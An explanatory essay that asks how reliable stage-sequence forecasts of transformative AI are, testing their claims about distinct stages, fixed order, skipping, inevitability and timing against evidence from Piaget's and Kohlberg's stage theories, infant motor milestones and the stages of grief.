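# How reliable are stage sequences for forecasting transformative AI?

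## What a stage-sequence forecast claims

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Many people forecast it in stages, in which AI first automates programming, then automates AI research, then surpasses people at everything. A stage is a period that differs in kind, not only in degree, from the periods before and after it. In a stage-sequence forecast, the forecaster assumes a series of stages and derives what comes next from it, usually with a milestone (a defined event or ability) to mark the start of each stage.

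The definition of transformative AI comes from Karnofsky's 2016 essay *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He roughly defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, then gave a more detailed definition that AI can meet in any of three ways. The first is being able to do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that drives a transition on that scale. The second is being able to do, for about what human workers cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. The third is being the main driver of the transition itself, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be. Karnofsky wanted to include AI that changes the world while lacking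 many human abilities, and he thought many paths could lead to transformative AI, so his definition doesn't specify the stages of its development.

Readers often underestimate how large a change "transformative AI" refers to. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, blamed this partly on talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much smaller change. His charts of six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history show a far larger change after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

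Forecasts can also confuse what AI is able to do with the effect it has. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) define transformative AI by ability, as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than humans, and then quote Karnofsky's definition by effect as if it were equivalent. The two are not quite equivalent, because a machine that can do a job changes little until somebody puts it to work. Growiec and colleagues suspect that slow adoption explains AI's disappointing economic impact outside a few uses such as coding. Karnofsky, whose detailed version also lists abilities, conceded that neither of his versions strictly implies the other. So a forecaster who names a year for transformative AI may mean the year AI gains the ability or the year it has the effect, and these could be years apart.

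### Three examples

In July 2024 news came out that OpenAI had shown its staff a ladder of five levels. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) listed them as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations, the last meaning AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. The ladder, as listed, includes no dates and no explanation of how one level leads to the next.

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company automates coding, then AI research, and within about a year reaches superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

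In December 2025, the same group, the AI Futures Project, followed it with a quantitative model, the *AI Futures Model*. Its main milestones are the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that can do all of an AI company's coding work, and the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI that can do all AI research without human researchers. Superintelligence comes after both. Users can change the assumptions to get new dates.

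### Five claims that can come apart

People tend to accept or reject forecasts like these whole. But a forecaster who lays out stages may be making as many as five claims:

1. the stages are distinct, each differing in kind from its neighbours;
2. their order is fixed, the same in every case;
3. none can be skipped, so that nobody reaches the last stage without having passed through all the others;
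4. the later stages are inevitable, whatever people choose; and
5. their timing can be estimated.

Any one of these can be false while the other four are true. In an invented example, a surveyor forecasts that each of the many villages along a river will cross it first by ferry, then by a wooden bridge, then by a stone one, with twenty years between stages.

A stage-sequence forecast claims that its stages are distinct, and this can be false even when the rest of the forecast is right. Suppose a surveyor predicts when villages will replace their ferries with wooden bridges, and later the wooden bridges with stone ones. Every village builds jetties out from both banks a plank at a time, shortening the ferry's trip each year until the jetties meet. Masons then replace the timber with stone, beam by beam. Every village goes through the stages in the predicted order and on the predicted dates,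 without skipping any. But no village changes from one kind of crossing to another on any particular day, so the surveyor's boundaries between stages are arbitrary.

The order could also fail. Half the villages might start with a wooden bridge, lose it to a flood after twenty years, run a ferry for the next twenty and then build a stone bridge. Every village would still have used all three crossings and have its stone bridge in year forty.

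Skipping a stage is different from taking the stages out of order. Some villages might keep the ferry for forty years and then go straight to stone. Those villages would have skipped a stage, but no village would have taken the stages in the wrong order.

Inevitability fails if a few village councils vote to keep their wooden bridges for good. The other villages still move through the stages in order and on schedule, so the timing estimate holds conditionally: if a village builds in stone, it does so twenty years after it built in wood. Timing fails on its own if every village must pass through all three stages in order, but one waits four years for stone and another waits three hundred, and the surveyor can't measure any difference between them that would explain the gap.

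Something similar has happened in research on how businesses grow. In *A Terminal Assessment of Stages Theory*, Levie and Lichtenstein (2010) collected 104 stage models of business growth from 1962 to 2006 and reviewed attempts to test them. They found support for the claim that growing firms show distinguishable stages at different times, but none for the claim that all firms follow the same sequence. The modellers had also never agreed on the number of stages. Most of the general models had three, four or five, and some had as many as eleven.

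In a 1994 study they cite, by Eggers, Leahy and Churchill, every founder could place their company in one of five defined stages without ambiguity, yet nearly 40% of the companies did not follow the predicted path. This is a particular problem for anyone who trusts a sequence because its stages are easy to recognise, since the founders' ease in naming a stage was no evidence about what came next.

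Claims about order need evidence from longitudinal studies, which *The Hitchhiker's guide to longitudinal models* defines as gathering repeated observations of the same individuals over time. Observing each individual only once yields population averages, and an individual's path can differ greatly from the average. *Do overweight children necessarily make overweight adults?* gives this caution about growth curves.

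AI poses a further problem because it is unclear what would count as an individual. Psychologists can follow thousands of children and management scholars can follow thousands of firms, but AI has only one history. A forecaster can treat companies or fields of work as separate cases. However, the companies borrow each other's methods and hire each other's staff, so they are weak as independent tests of whether the order of stages is fixed.

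### Four things that look alike

The sequence "coding, then research, then superintelligence" could come from a classification, a causal model, a scenario or a story of development. Different observations would count against each, so it matters which one the author means.

A classification sorts things into named kinds. Fortune (2024) described OpenAI's levels as a classification system for tracking the company's progress towards artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks). A classification is flawed if an AI system fits two levels at once, or none, or if competent judges cannot agree where to put it. The order in which systems appear is irrelevant. Once a company uses the levels to track progress, however, it also claims that AI will reach them in order, and an AI that could innovate before it could act reliably as an agent would count against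 that claim.

A causal model explains what produces what. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, use the test that different starting facts would have led to a different outcome. They contrast causal models with models that only extend a trend without explaining what drives it. In the AI Futures Model, automating coding speeds up AI research because the company can implement its experiments faster, until it runs short of computing power to run them. It would count against this model if a company had a true Automated Coder but its research hardly sped up, even after accounting for any shortage of computing power.

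A causal model relies less on distinct stages than one might expect. The AI Futures Project uses the same formulas throughout, and calls the three periods "natural stages" because new dynamics emerge at the milestones. Other modellers do not separate the coding stage from the research stage. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, treats software engineering and research taste (the judgement of which experiments are worth running) as one skill. METR acknowledges that, because of this simplification, the model covers the time until AI automates research but not how fast things move afterwards. The boundary between the two stages is thus at least partly a modelling choice that depends on what modellers want to calculate.

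A scenario follows one possible path in detail. Armstrong and colleagues class scenarios as conditional predictions, which state what follows if certain conditions hold. The AI Futures Project accordingly presented *AI 2027* as "one of many possible futures". Eli Lifland, a co-author, said on the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people a specific hypothesis to work with, even if it is unlikely. For instance, the scenario's AIs have a particular set of goals, and Lifland recalled that the team gave those goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

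A scenario therefore loses little credibility when its details don't come true. It loses a lot if its conditions are met but its outcomes don't follow, or if one of its steps turns out to be impossible. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, published five scenarios that vary by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or several compete. Each has two endings, and the exercise doesn't fail just because at least nine of the ten won't happen. *AI 2027* is harder to judge because it also had the stated aim of predictive accuracy. Lifland says that on the largest questions the team tried to write down what it thought most likely, so those parts can be scored as ordinary forecasts. A piece can also take the form of a scenario without predicting anything. The same group's *AI 2040: Plan A* is a proposal for what governments should do, as Rodriguez and Cox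 (2026) point out in introducing an interview about it.

Someone who tells a story of development presents its path as the natural one. *Explaining Development and Change in Organizations* (Van de Ven and Poole, 1995) calls this pattern life-cycle theory and counts Jean Piaget's stages of child development and Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development among the examples. In this theory, there is a single sequence, each stage keeps what the earlier ones gained, and the end is already present in the beginning, as the oak is in the acorn. Outside events can affect how the process shows itself but not where it leads.

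Sometimes a rule fixes the order of stages. Van de Ven and Poole give the example of the steps that the US Food and Drug Administration requires of any firm with a new drug. No rule obliges AI companies to automate coding before research. Van de Ven and Poole also describe another kind of change, in which people choose a goal and look for ways to reach it. Several routes may then work equally well, and the choice is limited by prerequisites, the things a later step cannot happen without. AI development is run by companies with declared goals, and it resembles this kind of change at least as much as it resembles an acorn growing into an oak.

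*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's story of development, which puts the first chemical structures, living things, brains and human technology on one exponential curve. The curve reaches the "Singularity" in the mid-2040s, a fusion of human and machine intelligence that he has called our "destiny". A case that reached the same end by another route, or that turned back with nothing in its way, would in principle count against such a story, but the person telling it can call any such case delayed or immature. Van de Ven and Poole warn that a researcher who expects a certain number of stages will too easily see them in any complicated process.

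Because there is only one history to check a pattern against, Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that the past had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would still hold. They try this on the economist Robin Hanson's model, which uses the spacing of past revolutions in human life to predict the date of the next one. Without large coal deposits in Europe, the industrial revolution might well have come later and the spacing would have been different, so the pattern is a poor candidate for a law of development.

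### Why forecasters use stages at all

Forecasters of transformative AI cannot start from a base rate (the frequency of similar events in the past), as an insurer can when estimating fire risk, because transformative AI has never arrived before. Karnofsky's nearest comparisons are the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which are only two cases in about ten thousand years. The AI Futures Project compared its task to predicting the course of a third world war, but with less guidance from past cases. Forecasters therefore have to build up the answer from parts.

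The bare question is also too vague to answer well. Karnofsky's main complaint about surveys of AI experts was that most respondents seemed to answer off the cuff, without breaking the question into smaller pieces that someone could investigate. In a 2023 survey of AI academics that the AI Futures Project cites, the median date for human-level AI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. When the host of AXRP asked Lifland why he had expected superhuman AI as early as 2027, Lifland first asked which kind, because the answer changes with the milestone.

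People inside a company could more or less check, on a given day, whether an AI can do all of the company's coding, while historians could argue for decades about whether AI has transformed the world. Forecasting the checkable event also makes it possible to see, years later, who was right, which was one of the stated reasons for writing *AI 2027* in such detail.

These are good reasons for using milestones, but they don't show that AI development happens in stages. A forecaster can estimate dates for an Automated Coder, a Superhuman AI Researcher and a superintelligence, and revise each date as evidence comes in, without assuming that any of them begins a period different in kind from the one before, that they must arrive in that order, or that the later ones will arrive at all.

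## Stages and fixed order in child development

Psychologists have divided childhood into stages since the early twentieth century, and they make many of the same claims about children that stage-sequence forecasters make about AI. Unlike AI forecasters, they can check those claims against many separate children.

Researchers have tested Jean Piaget's stages of thinking, Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning and the steps by which babies learn to walk. The order of the stages usually held up better than other claims about them, though some of that order came from how researchers defined the stages or built the tests.

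### What makes a stage more than a label

Anyone can divide a gradual process into parts and name them. In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists tried to work out what else a part needs to count as a true stage. John Flavell took up this question in a 1971 paper on the properties of stages.

A simple test shows what they had in mind. An adult lays out two equal rows of counters and then spreads one of them out. Young children tend to say that the longer row now has more counters, while older children say that the number hasn't changed. Psychologists call this understanding conservation, and they test it for length, weight, area and other quantities too. To show that conservation belongs to a new stage of thinking, a psychologist would need evidence that:

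- the older children think about the problem in a different way, and aren't just quicker or more attentive;
- the other abilities that depend on this way of thinking appear at about the same time;
- the abilities of this stage come after those of the stage before, in every child and every culture; and
- the new way of thinking builds on the old one and absorbs it.

A stage would be distinct if it brought a change in kind, with abilities that arrive together. A fixed order would rule out reversals, and if each stage builds on the last, nobody can skip one. None of this determines when a stage should start. *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory* (Brainerd, 1978) quotes a 1960 passage in which Piaget was explicit about this. He thought it mattered little if children in New Guinea grasped certain ideas in geometry much earlier or later than children in Geneva, as long as the ideas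 came in the same order in both places.

Brainerd thought that a series of stages could describe children accurately without explaining anything about them. For example, a psychoanalyst might tell a mother that her one-year-old sucks his thumb because he is in the oral stage. This explanation is circular, because the oral stage can only be detected through behaviour like thumb-sucking. Brainerd contrasted this with Coghill's five stages of movement in salamander embryos, which run from the first muscle contractions to swimming. Coghill tied each stage to changes in the nervous system that a biologist can measure without observing the embryo's movement, so naming the stage adds information.

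Some of the replies published alongside Brainerd's paper argued that he was asking too much. Ennis pointed out that scientists used atoms and genes to explain things before they could measure either independently. Even "the boss is grumpy today" partly explains why she snapped at an employee, since it suggests that the employee hadn't blundered. Flavell replied that a stage could explain a child's answers even if nobody knew what had caused the stage. That defence works only if the stage accounts for many different abilities. Berndt, who also defended Piaget, conceded that without evidence that stages do this, critics could fairly call stage explanations circular.

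### When the tests create the order

Brainerd's main objection to treating a fixed order as strong evidence for stages was that many such orders are true by definition. Multiplying whole numbers means adding the same number repeatedly, so a child who can multiply must already be able to add. An order that no upbringing can change would normally suggest that the child's biology sets it, but psychologists could confirm this one in every child and learn nothing about how the brain matures.

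Brainerd used the term "measurement sequence" for a sequence in which the later ability consists of the earlier one plus something else, so any valid test of the later ability also tests the earlier one. He argued that many of Piaget's sequences are like this. For instance, a child who can't match two rows of counters can't understand that the rows still match after an adult spreads one out.

Berndt answered that children don't always do a task the way an adult's logic requires. A child who had memorised the multiplication tables might multiply before learning to add. Similarly, in one of Fischer's experiments, preschool children could act out a pretend story with three independent dolls before they could manage one with two. In another experiment, children mastered a simple sorting task and a harder task that contained it at almost the same time. So an order that looks logically necessary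 still needs to be checked against evidence.

Even a true measurement sequence doesn't explain why the later ability takes as long as it does to develop. Gibson, an anatomist, gave the example of a child who knows the alphabet but doesn't yet have the motor control to write. She thought brain maturation might well determine the timing in such cases, and that a measurement sequence wasn't evidence for or against this.

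Berndt also corrected Brainerd's argument that a fixed order can't count as evidence for stages at all because some sequences are true by definition. That follows only if all of a theory's sequences are true by definition. If only some are, the others can still test the theory fairly. It is worth separating the two kinds of sequence in AI forecasts too. If a forecaster defines an AI researcher as an AI that can also do all the coding, automated coding can't come after the AI researcher, so its coming first doesn't support the forecast.

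### Piaget's stages of thinking

Piaget described four stages, and Macmillan's *Piaget's Stages of Cognitive Development* gives the usual ages. In the sensorimotor stage, from birth to two, babies learn through their senses and movements and come to understand that things still exist when out of sight. In the preoperational stage, from two to seven, children use words and symbols but fail conservation tests. In the concrete operational stage, from seven to eleven, they can mentally undo a change, so they see that a spread-out row of objects could go back to how it was. In the formal operational stage, from around eleven, they can reason about hypothetical cases.

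Flavell (1982) pointed out in *On Cognitive Development* that if these stages are real, a child's thinking at any one time should be at about the same level whatever the problem. Piaget's collaborator Bärbel Inhelder suggested something close to this for the concrete operational stage. She thought its abilities were absent before age five or six and almost all present by eight.

The studies Brainerd reviewed showed a much more gradual process. Children can put objects in order of size and draw simple chains of inference well before the concrete operational stage should begin. They understand conservation of number and length fairly early, conservation of quantity somewhat later, and conservation of area very late. Some abilities that belong to the concrete operational stage don't appear until the formal operational stage should have started. One of these is class inclusion, the understanding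 that a bunch of roses and tulips contains more flowers than roses.

Researchers often supported the idea that abilities develop together by showing that children who do well on one task also do well on another. Fischer and two colleagues showed that this is little evidence by finding a correlation of 0.88 between skill at classifying objects and shoe size in a sample of children aged two to seven. Any two things that increase with age will correlate in a group of children of different ages, and most of the correlations that Piagetians relied on were well below 0.88.

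#### Overlapping waves

Robert Siegler proposed an alternative to stages, which he called overlapping waves. In his account, a child who finds a better way to add keeps using the old way too. She uses different methods for different sums, and over months or years comes to rely more on the better ones. If a researcher plots how often the child uses each method at each age, the line for each method rises and then falls as another rises. The child doesn't switch from one method to the next at any particular age, so a researcher who wants to assign her to a stage has to pick a cut-off.

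Krenger, Bagnoud and Thevenot (2026), in *The Evolution of Finger Counting Strategies in Addition*, followed 207 Swiss children to see how they learn to add. The researchers filmed each child solving sums every six months from age four and a half to seven and a half, seven times in all. Every child got ten easy sums with no number above five. Those who solved at least eight of them went on to sums like 3 + 8, which are hard to show on two hands.

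The researchers looked for three ways of using fingers. To add 3 and 2 by "modelling", a child holds up three fingers on one hand and two on the other, then counts them all. In "concrete counting-on", she also puts both numbers on her fingers, but counts them in a single run from one to five. In "counting-on", she starts from three and raises only two fingers, for four and five. Later she does the sum in her head.

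Krenger and colleagues found that children typically went through the methods in that order. A second rater agreed with 95% of the codings they checked, so careless scoring is unlikely to explain the order. However, a child could use more than one method in a session, and the researchers recorded every method they saw instead of assigning each child to a stage. Children who used concrete counting-on also tended to do poorly on the sums. The researchers think these children have understood something new about numbers but can't yet make full use of it. If they are right, anyone who tracks only the scores could mistake progress for a setback.

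Some children may skip steps, depending on the sum. Krenger and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Bagnoud's team tested six-year-olds twice, five months apart. The children tended to go straight from modelling to working in their heads for sums like 3 + 3, but more often went through counting-on first when the two numbers were different. Some children who seemed to skip a method may have picked it up and dropped it between the two tests.

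Lautrey (2018), in *Cognitive Development Is a Reconstruction Process that May Follow Different Pathways*, argues that children can come to understand number by several routes. Babies can roughly estimate large quantities, and they use a separate system to track up to three or four objects exactly. Toddlers add one-to-one matching, finger counting and the recited list of number words. Several of these serve the same purpose, so one can replace another, and children can differ in which they rely on. Lautrey admits that his framework is largely hypothetical, but it shows how children could reach the same ability through different steps.

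#### The case for Piaget

Some evidence favours broad stages. In his reply to Brainerd, the biologist Herman Epstein described Webb's study of children aged six to eleven with IQs of 160. None of them showed formal reasoning until close to age eleven, but they then reached a mature level within a few months, while children of normal IQ took a year or more. If formal reasoning depended only on general mental ability, the youngest children should have shown it years early. The result fits the idea that something that matures with age has to be in place first.

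In their 1996 paper *In Defense of Piaget's Theory*, Orlando Lourenço and Armando Machado replied to ten common criticisms and argued that critics had often attacked a theory Piaget didn't hold. Piaget treated ages as rough indications, so finding an ability at a younger age doesn't refute his order of stages. The simplified tasks on which younger children succeed may also measure something easier. For example, a child can see that two rows have the same number of counters without understanding that the numbers must be equal. Lourenço and Machado added that Piaget expected children to perform unevenly across tasks, because his stages classify forms of thinking rather than children.

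Saying that a child can be at one stage for number and another for area is a good defence against the evidence about ages, but it makes the stages much less useful for prediction. If she has reached the concrete operational stage for number, we learn little from that about how she will do on tasks involving area. For this reason, Flavell doubted by 1978 that broad stages would survive, though he expected psychologists to go on finding orderly steps within narrower domains such as number.

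### Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning

Kohlberg gave people moral dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and scored their reasons rather than their choices. At stage 1 people worry about punishment, and at stage 2 about their own interests. At stage 3 they want to please others, and at stage 4 they want to uphold the law. At stage 5 they appeal to a social contract, and at stage 6 to universal principles. Kohlberg claimed that everyone who moves up goes through the stages in this order, without skipping any.

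Kohlberg's main evidence was a study of American boys that began in the mid-1950s. According to study notes from tutor2u, he first followed 75 boys, aged 10 to 16 at the start, for 12 years. In 1983 he, Anne Colby, John Gibbs and Marcus Lieberman published the results of 20 years of interviews. They analysed 58 of the participants, who had been interviewed every three or four years, some into their thirties.

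No one in that sample skipped a stage. Participants had moved down in about one in twenty comparisons between consecutive interviews. An even larger share appeared to drop when the researchers retested people after only a few weeks, so measurement error could account for all of the regressions.

Averaged across participants, the change was gradual. Macmillan's *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24*, a graph based on the 1983 data, shows stages 1 and 2 declining sharply in early adolescence, stage 3 rising and then falling, and stage 4 rising steadily into early adulthood. This pattern looks much like Siegler's waves. Colby and her colleagues also found that a participant typically gave around two thirds of his reasons at one stage and most of the rest at an adjacent stage. A person's stage is therefore roughly the centre of a spread that moves upwards over the years.

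#### Did the scoring produce the result?

Kohlberg and Richard Kramer had analysed the same participants in 1969 and found that some young men who had reasoned conventionally at school seemed to fall back to self-interest at university. Kohlberg and his colleagues then revised the stage definitions and scoring rules, and most of the regressions disappeared. Critics objected that this was circular, because researchers who can redefine the stages after seeing who went backwards can make almost any set of interviews fit the sequence.

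Kohlberg's team replied that they had written the new rules using only a small group of the participants. They then scored the other interviews without knowing who had given which answers or at what age, so they couldn't have fitted the rules to those interviews one by one. Later longitudinal studies in Turkey and Israel also found little skipping or regression under the new scoring. The reply answers most of the objection. Some doubt remains about the American results because the team already knew from the 1969 analysis what kind of answer had caused the trouble when they wrote the rules, and blind scoring can't correct for that.

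Tests that don't use the interviews have given conflicting results. Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001), in *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, asked 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high school students to sort statements typical of different stages by sophistication. The students' rankings matched Kohlberg's order. This shows that people recognise the later statements as more advanced, but they could do so without having gone through the stages themselves.

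In *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, Hofmann, Miller and Epstein used the Defining Issues Test, on which people rate ready-made considerations instead of explaining their own. They repeated an earlier study with 234 people in three age groups, including a more representative group of adults, and found no clear evidence that the stages came in a particular order. Because they compared people of different ages instead of following anyone over time, their result is only weak evidence against the order that Colby and her colleagues saw in individuals.

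Stage 6 had less support than the other stages. No participant in Kohlberg's long-term study reached it under the revised scoring, so his own data did not support it as a prediction about what people will do. His team removed it from the scoring manual, but Kohlberg kept it as a theoretical endpoint because he thought a theory of moral development needs one.

### How babies learn to walk

The *WHO Motor Development Study* (2006) followed 816 children in Ghana, India, Norway, Oman and the United States. Trained fieldworkers visited every month in the first year and every two months in the second, and the children's caretakers also kept records. The study tracked six milestones and estimated the ages by which 1% and 99% of healthy children would reach each one.

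| Milestone | 1% of children by (months) | 99% of children by (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting without support | 3.8 | 9.2 |
| Standing with assistance | 4.8 | 11.4 |
| Crawling on hands and knees | 5.2 | 13.5 |
| Walking with assistance | 5.9 | 13.7 |
| Standing alone | 6.9 | 16.9 |
| Walking alone | 8.2 | 17.6 |

About 90% of the children reached the five milestones other than crawling in the same order. The age ranges overlap so much that a few children walk alone at eight months while others can't yet sit up at nine, so the order is visible only when each child is followed over time.

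Crawling is different, as 4.3% of the children never crawled on their hands and knees. They still learned to walk, so crawling isn't a prerequisite for walking. The difference may be that standing is close to being part of walking, since a child who walks alone has to hold herself upright, whereas crawling is another way of getting around. Some babies shuffle along on their bottoms instead, or go straight to walking.

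An optional step may still be useful. *Association between infant crawling characteristics and fundamental movement skill development* reports that preschool children who had crawled too little as babies tended to have weaker movement skills. The researchers caution that this doesn't show crawling too little caused the weaker skills, since they didn't measure the abilities crawling might have trained.

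The timing of the milestones also depends on how adults raise children. *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting* describes a Jamaican community where caregivers value early sitting and walking and encourage both with massage and stretching. The 29 infants there tended to sit and walk earlier than 26 infants from outside the community. In Tajikistan, where many families keep babies for long periods in cradles that restrict their movement, 269 infants sat, crawled and walked late. Forecasts based only on the ages from one of these places would be wrong for the other.

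### Putting a number on order

Test results always include some exceptions, so researchers need a way to decide how many are too many. The sociologist Louis Guttman devised one in the 1940s. Fischer considered Guttman's method and longitudinal studies the only two adequate ways to test a developmental order, and noted that many of Piaget's sequences had failed when researchers used either.

In an invented example, six children take conservation tests for number, quantity, weight and volume, which a psychologist expects them to master in that order. A 1 means the child passed.

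| Child | Number | Quantity | Weight | Volume | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chloe | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dev | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ela | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the order were perfect, any child who passed one test would also have passed all the easier ones. Dev breaks this rule by passing weight but not quantity, and Ela by passing quantity but not number. Changing a single result for each of them would make them fit, so the psychologist counts two errors among 24 responses:

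reproducibility = 1 − (errors ÷ responses) = 1 − (2 ÷ 24) ≈ 0.92

Researchers usually require at least 0.90, and these tests narrowly meet this standard, but only under this way of counting errors. A stricter method compares each child's results with the pattern expected from the child's total score. Dev passed two tests, so he should have passed number and quantity. He failed quantity and passed weight instead, which counts as two errors. Ela also has two, so the figure drops to 1 − (4 ÷ 24), or about 0.83.

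Reproducibility can also be high when the results show hardly any order. Someone who knew nothing about the individual children could get 17 of the 24 results right, or 0.71, by guessing the most common result on each test: a pass for number and quantity, a fail for volume, and either for weight. The psychologist's 0.92 is much less impressive compared with 0.71 than with zero. If almost everyone passes the easiest test and almost no one passes the hardest, the guesser would score even higher, which leaves less room for the order to improve on the guesses.

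Even a perfect reproducibility score wouldn't show that the children go through distinct stages. If a group of children were asked whether they are taller than 100, 110, 120 and 130 centimetres, reproducibility would be exactly 1, although children grow gradually. Piaget put conservation of quantity, weight and volume in the same stage, so by his account a perfect order among them would not mark a boundary between stages.

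The figure also doesn't show what causes the order. It would be just as high if understanding number made it possible to understand quantity, if the maturing brain made each ability possible in turn, or if schools taught them in that order. The Swiss curriculum that Krenger and colleagues describe introduces basic counting procedures in Grade 1 and counting-on with number lines from Grade 2. Their study ended at the start of Grade 2, so the curriculum probably can't explain the order they found, though it might have in an older group. The cause matters for prediction because an order that came from lessons would change if schools rearranged them.

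### Which claims survived

Many people do not reach the later stages of thinking and moral reasoning. Epstein cited a review by Dasen which found that fewer than half of adults showed formal operations, even in developed countries. Few of Kohlberg's participants reached stage 5. By contrast, 99% of healthy children walk by about 18 months.

| Claim | Piaget's stages | Kohlberg's stages | Infant movement |
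|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct stages | No, not as broad periods; abilities appear over many years | Weakly; people mix neighbouring stages | Not tested; the milestones are events, not periods |
| Fixed order | For some abilities, though many sequences failed strict tests | Yes up to stage 4, with some doubt about the scoring | Mostly; about 90% of children shared an order for five milestones |
| No skipping | Doubtful; children may skip steps on some tasks | Yes up to stage 4, with the same doubt | No; 4.3% never crawled |
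| Inevitable later stages | No; many adults don't reach the last one | No; few reach stage 5 and none in the long study reached stage 6 | Nearly, for healthy children |
| Predictable timing | Only roughly; it varies with the task and the setting | Only roughly | Yes, but within ranges of 5 to 10 months that shift with upbringing |

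## The stages of grief: average paths and individual paths

The best-known stage theory outside child development holds that grieving people pass through denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance. In the most prominent test of a theory like this, participants' feelings peaked, on average, in the predicted order. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because feelings can peak in that order on average even if they don't for any one person in the group.

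### From dying patients to bereaved families

After interviewing terminally ill patients, the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross described the five stages of facing one's own death in her 1969 book *On Death and Dying*. *Stages of Grief Portrayed on the Internet* (Avis, Stroebe and Schut, 2021) traces how the stages became a theory of bereavement. The 1969 book already applied them to patients' families in one chapter. *On Grief and Grieving* (2005), which Kübler-Ross wrote with David Kessler, was specifically about bereavement, and a later book added a sixth stage, meaning. But interviews with dying patients couldn't show what their relatives would feel after the death, or in what order.

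By 2005 Kübler-Ross no longer claimed a fixed order. She and Kessler wrote that the stages "are not stops on some linear timeline in grief" and that not everyone goes through all of them. If people can skip stages or go through them in different orders, the stages are only a list of common responses to loss and can't be used to predict what a widow will feel next.

Many people still believe the stronger version. In a survey cited by Avis and colleagues, 30% of the general public said it was definitely true that grief goes through a predictable series of stages from denial to acceptance, and another 38% said it was probably true. Mental health professionals were more doubtful, with 8% answering "definitely" and 38% "probably". *Misconceptions on Grief and Bereaved People's Needs* reports that 94.8% of respondents endorsed the belief in an Italian survey of teachers, the general public, and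 health and social care workers outside mental health. Avis and colleagues also checked 72 websites about grief and found the five stages on 44, 18 of which didn't warn readers that the stages might come out of order.

### The Yale Bereavement Study

Other psychiatrists, including John Bowlby and Colin Murray Parkes, had their own accounts of how grief unfolds. In 1993 Selby Jacobs drew on these and on Kübler-Ross to propose that people go from numbness and disbelief to yearning, then to depression, and then to acceptance, all within about six months. Maciejewski, Zhang and colleagues (2007), in *An empirical examination of the stage theory of grief*, tested a similar sequence of disbelief, yearning, anger, depression and acceptance. Unlike Kübler-Ross's stages, this sequence includes yearning and leaves out bargaining.

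Researchers followed 233 bereaved people in Connecticut between January 2000 and January 2003. Psychiatric News reported that they had contacted 575 people, whom they found mainly through obituaries, advertisements and a support service for the widowed. About 84% of the participants had lost a spouse. Interviewers saw them at one to six months, six to twelve months, and one to two years after the death. Participants rated how often they had each feeling, from 1 (less than once a month) to 5 (several times a day).

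| Feeling | Average score, first six months | Average score, second year | Peak after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | 2.27 | 1.61 | 1 month |
| Yearning | 3.77 | 2.64 | 4 months |
| Anger | 1.87 | 1.55 | 5 months |
| Depression | 2.29 | 1.80 | 6 months |
| Acceptance | 4.11 | 4.70 | Rose throughout |

The last column comes from a second analysis, in which the researchers rescaled the scores for each feeling to run from 0 to 1. This makes it easier to compare when the feelings peaked, but it removes the differences in how common they were. The feelings peaked in exactly the predicted order.

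People then read the same data in opposite ways. In the press release *Study confirms normal patterns of grief, highlights yearning*, Dana-Farber, the cancer institute where co-author Holly Prigerson worked, announced that the data had confirmed the stage theory. But the paper's abstract describes the main result as "counter to stage theory", because disbelief was not the dominant feeling at first. Prigerson told Psychiatric News, "Our results both confirm and disconfirm the stage theory of grief."

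She was right, because the theory makes two separate predictions. The rescaled scores supported its prediction about when each feeling peaks, but the original scores went against its prediction about which feeling dominates at a given time. Acceptance was the most common feeling from the start, and yearning was the most common negative feeling throughout. The second prediction matters more for a theory of distinct stages, and the averages show no period of disbelief that gave way to a period of yearning.

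The order of the peaks is also less striking than it looks. Prigerson called the odds of getting this exact order by chance minuscule. Five feelings can peak in 120 different orders, so the chance would be 1 in 120 if all orders were equally likely. But a critic of stages would also expect disbelief to fade from the beginning and acceptance to keep growing, so disbelief would peak first and acceptance last. The other three feelings, yearning, anger and depression, can peak in only six orders, and their peaks were just a month apart. All the negative feelings also peaked within the first interview period, so a participant interviewed only once in that period gave no information about which of her own feelings had peaked first.

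The choice of participants may also have favored the theory. The researchers excluded people with complicated grief, a severe and lasting form of grief, and people whose relatives had died by murder, suicide or other unnatural causes. Most participants were older widows who had been able to prepare for the death, and those who had known for at least six months that their relative's illness was terminal reported more acceptance. After the paper came out, parents of murdered children wrote to Prigerson, dismayed that acceptance was the most common feeling. She replied that the findings applied to natural deaths later in life.

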